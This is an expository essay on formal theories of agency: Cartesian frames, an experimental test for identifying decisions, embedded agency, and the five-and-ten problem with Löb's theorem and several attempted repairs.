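A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each option the agent has and a column for each way the environment might be. Each entry is the world that results. The table contains no utilities or probabilities. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, starts with an agent that may carry an umbrella:

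| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| No umbrella | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

The agent can ensure a set of worlds if at least one row lies entirely inside the set. It can prevent the set if at least one row lies entirely outside it, and it controls the set if it can do both. Here the agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It can ensure that it stays dry by carrying the umbrella, but it can't prevent itself from staying dry, because the sun may shine. It can't ensure that it carries an umbrella exactly when it rains, because in each row this condition holds in only one of the two columns.

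Now add a row for "umbrella only if it rains", and then another for "umbrella only if it is sunny". Four worlds make 16 possible sets:

| Rows | Sets it can ensure | Sets it can prevent | Sets it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| the original two | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| with "only if it rains" | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| with "only if it is sunny" as well | 9 | 9 | 4 |

An agent that gains a new row can still ensure and prevent everything it could before. In this example, the agent gained the new rows by seeing the weather before choosing. By Garrabrant's definition, an agent can observe rain if, for any two of its rows, it also has a row that matches the first when it rains and the second when it doesn't. The full set of four rows meets this condition. An agent that learns more before it acts therefore has a larger action set, just as looking at the egg gave the cook the policy "bowl if good, throw away if rotten".

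*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* notes that adding rows can also make an event unobservable in this sense. Suppose the agent gets a machine that can turn a sunny day into a rainy one. To observe rain, it would now need a row for "make it rain if it isn't raining, and otherwise leave the weather alone". In the sunny column, this row would have to produce rain exactly when there was no rain, which is impossible. The agent could still observe whether it was going to rain anyway, if the worlds in the table recorded that separately.

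Control in this sense is all or nothing. If we add a column where a meteor strikes before the agent is born, every row contains the meteor world, so the agent controls nothing, no matter how unlikely the meteor is. An expected-utility agent's choice would not change, because the meteor would contribute the same amount to every row's expected utility.

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, a paper with the same title, put utilities in the table for a driver who likes a sea view:

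| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| New country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Discovering the country road raises the most she can guarantee herself from 5 to 6. She no longer has any reason to take the highway, but the seaside road is still the best choice if she is sure of sun.

Garrabrant and colleagues also treat two rows with identical entries as one action, so we can't count an agent's actions until we have decided which differences between worlds matter. If we describe the worlds in the umbrella table only as wet or dry, "umbrella" and "umbrella only if it rains" both give dry in every column. The other two rows both give wet in rain and dry in sun, so the four actions become two. An agent that dislikes carrying an umbrella in the sun needs the finer description, and it still has four actions.

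### A test for decisions

We can draw up such a table only if we already know which variables the agent chooses. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose identifying these variables by experiment. Roughly, a variable is a decision if changing its consequences would change the rule that sets it.

They give the example of a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The chance of getting the cheese is then

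- right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

If an experimenter lowers q to 0.1, the two figures swap and the mouse should go left. The same happens if the experimenter leaves q unchanged and lowers p to 0.25, so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way. The mouse's choice is a decision because its rule for choosing responds to both changes. Changing q alone leaves the ice as slippery as before, so the rule that takes the mouse from its choice to its position stays the same, and its position is therefore not a decision.

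The experimenter has to make the change in a way the mouse can learn about, such as moving the cheese in every trial. Moving it once, after the mouse has formed a habit, would show nothing. The change also has to be large enough. With q = 0.6, going right still succeeds 55 per cent of the time, so the experimenter couldn't tell whether a mouse that kept going right was choosing well or not choosing at all.

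A rock that happens to block a pipe fails the test, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The test therefore distinguishes the rock from an agent, even though the rock maximises some utility function on Shah's construction. The test also works in cases where measuring simplicity doesn't help, such as the mouse's choice between left and right. That choice takes only one bit to describe, so attributing a goal to the mouse can't make the description shorter.

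Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where we draw its boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy if actions had different effects, but a trained policy that no longer learns generally would not change. They consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But including that process also makes the test easy to pass. If a mason had cut the rock to fit the pipe, the rock and the mason together would count as an agent.

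### The agent as part of its world

Kenton and colleagues' experimenter can change what actions lead to from outside the system, but an agent working out its own decision is not outside it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a video game player, who is separate from the game and affects it only through the controller, with a robot that is part of the world it is trying to change. The robot's choice is itself a fact about that world, and the robot takes only one action, so it is unclear what it should compare that action with.

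The world may also contain other copies of the agent. Suppose two copies of a program each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the agent is one copy, its table has a column for each choice the other might make, and defecting is better by 1 in both columns. If the agent is both copies together, the table has only one column, in which cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so the agent should cooperate.

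Even without copies, an agent that can reason about itself may fail at a very easy problem. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Suppose it already knows that it will take the $5. If it compares actions by conditional probability, as in Jeffrey's formula, it has to calculate

P(gets $10 | takes $10) = P(gets $10 and takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0

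which has no value.

An agent that uses logical proof instead can get a definite answer and still choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that knows its own code and the code of its world. The program can take a 5 or a 10, and the world pays out whichever bill it takes. The program spends some time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof where x is greater than y, and otherwise it takes the 10.

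It seems that the program should never find such a proof. But consider the sentence S, "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0":

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. Given enough time, the program finds it.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the program takes the 5.
3. It then gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take the 10. In standard logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
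5. So if S is provable, S is true. The program can prove this by going through steps 1 to 4 itself.
6. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S.
7. So the program can prove S, and it takes the 5.

The program gets $5 less than it could have without making a logical error or believing anything false. S is true only because the program takes the 5, so it doesn't show what would happen if the program took the 10. More computation makes the outcome worse here, because a program that stopped searching early would take the 10 by default.

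### Attempted repairs

One fix is to remove the default and have the program take whichever bill is better according to the first proof it finds about both. If it tries short proofs first, it will quickly prove that taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 10, and it will take the 10. But misleading proofs like the one above can be short too. If we make the world's code more complicated without changing what it does, the direct proof gets longer, and the program may find a misleading one first.

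Another approach is to make the agent slightly unsure what it will do, which avoids dividing by zero. A robot may know its own program perfectly but not whether its hardware will fail. Suppose a robot nearly always takes a left path worth 5. The right path is worth 10, but the robot would take it only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would do other things worth −100. Its expected utility given that it goes right is then −100, so it keeps going left. This is confounding again, because damage causes both the right turn and the bad outcome. The doctor could correct for stone size by treating the choice of operation as an intervention. But when a robot's choice follows logically from its program, a different choice would require the program to give an output it can't give. Demski and Garrabrant point out that most accounts of counterfactuals don't cover logically impossible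 cases like this.

The agent could also learn from experience by occasionally acting at random. If it picks a bill at random in one round out of 100, it soon learns that the 10 pays 10, at an average cost of 2.5 cents per round. The agent must not be able to predict when it will do this, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the others. One way to ensure this is to have the agent do something else whenever it is too sure what it will do. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a similar rule for agents that use proofs. If an agent obeys any proof about its own action, an argument like the one above can lead it to take any action, so it must be willing to act against such a proof. If it proves that it won't take the 10, it takes the 10. Step 2 then fails, because a proof that leads the agent to take the 5 would also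 let it prove that it won't take the 10.

Random trials can give the wrong answer when other people respond to what they expect the agent to do. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. Suppose honest work is worth 20, a theft nobody could have predicted is worth 50, and an applicant who plans to steal isn't hired and gets 0. An agent that steals only in random trials will record 50 for stealing and 20 for honesty, but if it then makes stealing its policy, the interviewer will reject it and it will get 0.

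*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. Löb's theorem depends on certain assumptions about belief, for example that an agent which believes p, and believes that p implies q, also believes q. Many standard models of knowledge and belief include all of these assumptions. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the theorem. This would block step 6, but it wouldn't give the agent a way to work out what it would get for taking the 10.

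It would also take away a useful tool, because the circular reasoning that costs the other program $5 can let programs cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a program called FairBot, which reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Suppose two FairBots meet. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find it and cooperate, so the proof's conclusion is true. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the proof exists, so they do cooperate. With the payoffs above, each gets 2 instead of 1.

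Demski and Garrabrant study the problem because it shows that nobody has a full account of what choosing means for an agent inside its world, even when that world is simple and fully known. They aren't worried that future machines will take $5 over $10. People have no trouble with the choice. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might conclude that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but this strange prediction does no harm because it is about the worse option. The program makes its strange prediction about the $10, so it never takes the $10 and never finds out that the prediction was wrong.
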